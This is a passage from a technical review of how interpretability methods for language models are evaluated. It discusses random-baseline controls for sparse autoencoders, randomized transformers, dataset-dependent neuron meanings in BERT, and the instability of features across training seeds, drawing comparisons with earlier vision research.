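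The naming problems of Network Dissection and ACE also recurred in language models. In AxBench, wrong or overly narrow names accounted for most of the autoencoders' losses in detection.

Vision researchers had not measured the size of the difference. They usually compared discovery methods with each other or with saliency maps. The closest they came was testing whether discovered features carried labeled information at all. Rocchi and colleagues did this, but they didn't report how well the original activations would have done. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports results for both the original activations and the autoencoder features, using probes that sort pictures into 100 classes. With the vision-language model BLIP, accuracy was above 90% for the original activations and for every autoencoder. But the paper used these figures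 only to confirm that its probes were good enough for another experiment. The probes could also combine all of an autoencoder's features, so their accuracy doesn't show how well a single named feature would do against a CAV for the same concept.

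## Random baselines and data dependence in language models

Vision researchers criticized how people judged concept-based explanations for two reasons. Random pictures can also produce a high TCAV score, so a score needs a control, and a result can change with the pictures used to obtain it. Language-model researchers have since reported versions of both problems, mostly for sparse autoencoders.

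### Autoencoders with random parts

In a sparse autoencoder, the decoder contains the directions and the encoder determines when each one is active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the usual scores depend on training these parts. They trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 directions on Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and fixed, so only the encoder learns. In the frozen encoder, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, apart from an adjustable threshold. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts out random and can change, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher.

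For interpretability, GPT-4o mini described a feature from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. For probing, the researchers picked the feature that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it. For editing, they copied feature values from a word like "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

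The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. For one type of autoencoder, the averages over three runs were:

| Version | Variation in activations explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
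|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across several layers and models, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one feature and in 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines "match" them is therefore too strong, but the trained autoencoders' lead was often small. On the probing test, where guessing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing.

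That result is less surprising given that probing uses only the encoder's coefficients, and the encoder still learns normally when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder is a stricter control for probing and interpretability. The frozen-encoder version did worse on both, and only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of coming within the allowed distance of a given true feature. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a learned similarity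 of only about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Even a small amount of learning therefore raises scores on these tests considerably.

The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained none of the variation and performed at chance level on probing. Its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. These scores are close because neither autoencoder did much better than no edit.

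### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They made some features about 20,000 times as common as others to imitate the uneven frequencies found in language models. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of directions and told it how many should be active at a time.

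All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Leaving out a very rare feature hardly increases the reconstruction error, so training does little to make an autoencoder learn it. This makes rare spurious cues hard to find with autoencoders, and ACE also tends to discard them.

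When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a similar method, recovered 3 of the 3,200. This large difference makes it hard to say what the artificial test implies for real models. The features were also active independently of each other, unlike most concepts in text. However, TopK again recovered features best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features.

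### Randomizing the language model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model rather than the autoencoder, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they randomized all the weights except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. They then trained ordinary autoencoders on the activations of each version.

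A language model described 100 features per autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a passage. The scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped for the largest model, but the randomized versions scored lower for the smallest. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared. Those scores were close to chance, so the scoring procedure doesn't produce high scores for everything.

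A random network can produce describable features because it gives the same token similar activations each time. Suppose it turns "Paris" into activations near (3, 1) and most other words into activations near (0, 2). An autoencoder can find a direction for "Paris", and the description "the word Paris" will predict almost perfectly when that direction is active. The description is correct, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned.

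Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Entropy therefore does separate trained from randomized models, but high entropy alone doesn't make a feature meaningful, since the noise control had the highest entropy of all.

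The paper's original title was "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". The new title identifies the metrics as the problem, which fits the evidence better. According to a forum comment in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to how features were described and scored. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

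### What each control rules out

These controls randomize different things, so passing one says little about the others:

| Control | What the researchers randomize | What a clearly better score than the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random CAV | The choice of concept examples | Any set of examples would score as well |
| Frozen decoder | The dictionary's directions | Any directions would score as well |
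| Frozen encoder | The encoder's weights | Any pattern of activity would score as well |
| Randomized transformer | The language model's weights | The text and the network's design alone explain the score |
| Noise embeddings | The input for each token | The scoring procedure rewards anything |

A random CAV tests the score of one concept, while the autoencoder controls mostly test averages over a whole dictionary. A trained autoencoder may still contain many real features even if its average is no better than its control's, just as a single TCAV score can be valid even if the method often gives false positives.

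The frozen versions do have one advantage over a single random CAV, which is that they account for the search over features. Probing selects the best of 73,728 features, and it does the same for the control. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of that many random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.09 to any given concept, more than four times that of a typical random direction.

Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's random directions so that they varied in the same way as real activations. With completely random directions, the share of variation explained fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

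Some of the results may be close because the tests are imprecise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran tests from SAEBench, a standard collection, five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. For probing with one feature, two single runs had to differ by 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder and frozen decoder was 0.029. They averaged three runs, which lowers the threshold, but the test is still imprecise for gaps of this size. A newer version with 113 tasks, based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, needed a difference of only 0.004. Repeating the frozen comparison with it would show much more clearly how far the random versions fall short.

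Chanin also found that autoencoders could score lower on two other tests the longer they trained. This supports the more cautious conclusion of Korznikov and colleagues, who present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### One neuron, three meanings

The problem of data dependence appeared in language models before autoencoders became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, by looking at the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking objects out of bags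 and pockets.

The researchers then looked for patterns without knowing whether they were seeing a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons, 82% of random directions and 14% of random sets of sentences. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. In this small study of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, the patterns depended on the dataset, and random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons.

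One explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and the four datasets occupy different regions of the activation space. Suppose a neuron measures the first of two coordinates. If Quora's song questions lie near (9, 0) and Wikipedia's dates near (9, 8), each group will produce the neuron's highest activations in its own dataset, even if the neuron represents neither songs nor dates.

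Some directions had a more stable meaning. For 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation within a single dataset. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is still far more than expected by chance.

Modern interpretability scores wouldn't necessarily reveal this mistake. If the test passages also came from Quora, the explanation "questions about the meaning of songs" would predict neuron 221's activity well. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which is also good advice for autoencoder features. Autoencoders may have this problem less, since researchers designed them to separate the unrelated things a single neuron responds to.

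### The same text, different features

Only the neuron's apparent meaning changed in BERT, but an autoencoder's features can themselves change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same text in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They matched the features of each pair as favorably as possible and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

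In Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder, only 42% of features were shared between runs. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, 30% were shared. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had appeared in no other run. Many of these were easy to describe. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

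The amount of overlap between runs depends on the method. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found training robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that these earlier results came from smaller dictionaries and a different activation function. In their tests, larger dictionaries reduced the overlap and longer training increased it. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction stops improving long before the features become reproducible. In a small network that does arithmetic, reconstruction leveled off within 20 passes through the data, while agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000. A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction looks good may therefore stop much too early to get reproducible features.

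*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that don't recur have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but together they occupy regions of the activation space that do recur. As in the earlier example of wheels and ladders, the information can be reproducible even when its division into features is not. Naming or monitoring individual features still requires a reproducible division.

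There is less evidence on the effect of training text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares different amounts of training data and ways of selecting it, and concludes that autoencoders that behave similarly may not learn the same features. The text also seemed to matter in Smith and colleagues' experiment on harmful prompts, where further training on chat data helped.

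### Where the analogy with vision fails

Two lessons from vision also apply to language models. A plausible label is weak evidence about what a direction represents, and a high score means little until it is compared with the score of a suitable control. Otherwise, language models make the problems easier in some ways and harder in others.

Interventions are easier to check in text. Moving an image classifier's activations along a CAV for stripes only changes its class scores, which doesn't show whether the direction represents stripes or something that accompanies them. When Appapogu and colleagues steer a language model toward "animals", a reader can see whether the text it writes mentions animals.

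But even a successful intervention can mislead. Suppose a concept changes the first of two activations from 0 to 1, but later layers use only the second, which is always 0 in normal text. Copying the concept's value along the direction (0.71, 0.71), which combines the two, changes the activations from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). This changes the output, although the model never normally uses the concept this way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warned of illusions in this kind of intervention. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even good explanations can count as illusions under the earlier paper's definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how the researchers had trained and evaluated their methods.

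Language models can also write concept examples and describe features, so checking an interpretation on a second dataset takes far less work than photographing or labeling new objects. Automated scoring is more consistent than Bolukbasi's annotators, one of whom found patterns in 56% of the cases they examined and another in 92%. But the results for randomized transformers show that a machine can also write accurate descriptions of uninteresting features.

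Such automation is necessary because the dictionaries are so large. A person can look through ACE's 25 clusters for a class in an afternoon, but spending one minute on each of 131,000 features would take about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Researchers therefore score small samples, such as the 200 features per autoencoder in the study by Korznikov and colleagues, and thousands of features can be bad even when the average score is good.

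### Prediction or hindsight

Vision researchers anticipated the need for controls. Kim and colleagues compared concepts with random pictures in 2017, and Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights in 2018. Heap and colleagues cite the 2018 test as the basis for their own, nearly identical test on randomized transformers. Some saliency methods passed the 2018 test and others failed, so the vision results gave no basis for predicting whether autoencoders would pass.

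Evidence from vision models on random directions was mixed, so it didn't settle what to expect in language models. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of units were just as meaningful as single units, and Bolukbasi and colleagues later found the same in BERT. But in 2017, Bau and colleagues found that rotating a vision model's layer removed most of its matches with labeled concepts.

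Vision research did not predict data dependence in language models, because Bolukbasi and colleagues published their result two years before Ramaswamy and colleagues compared explanations from two probe datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues also suggested looking for similar illusions in images. It is less clear whether vision research predicted the influence of random seeds. Fel and colleagues measured in 2023 how much vision dictionaries changed between subsets of the data, but the results on autoencoders and random seeds appeared in both fields in 2025.

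The language-model papers also vary in how much they cite the vision work on concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite TCAV and Network Dissection, share two authors with the TCAV paper, and thank Been Kim for her comments. Paulo and Belrose cite none of the vision work on concepts. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, but not TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues, or the saliency paper that their title echoes. They also tried random autoencoders on CLIP, a vision model, and found that the trained features were not always clearly easier to recognize than the random ones.
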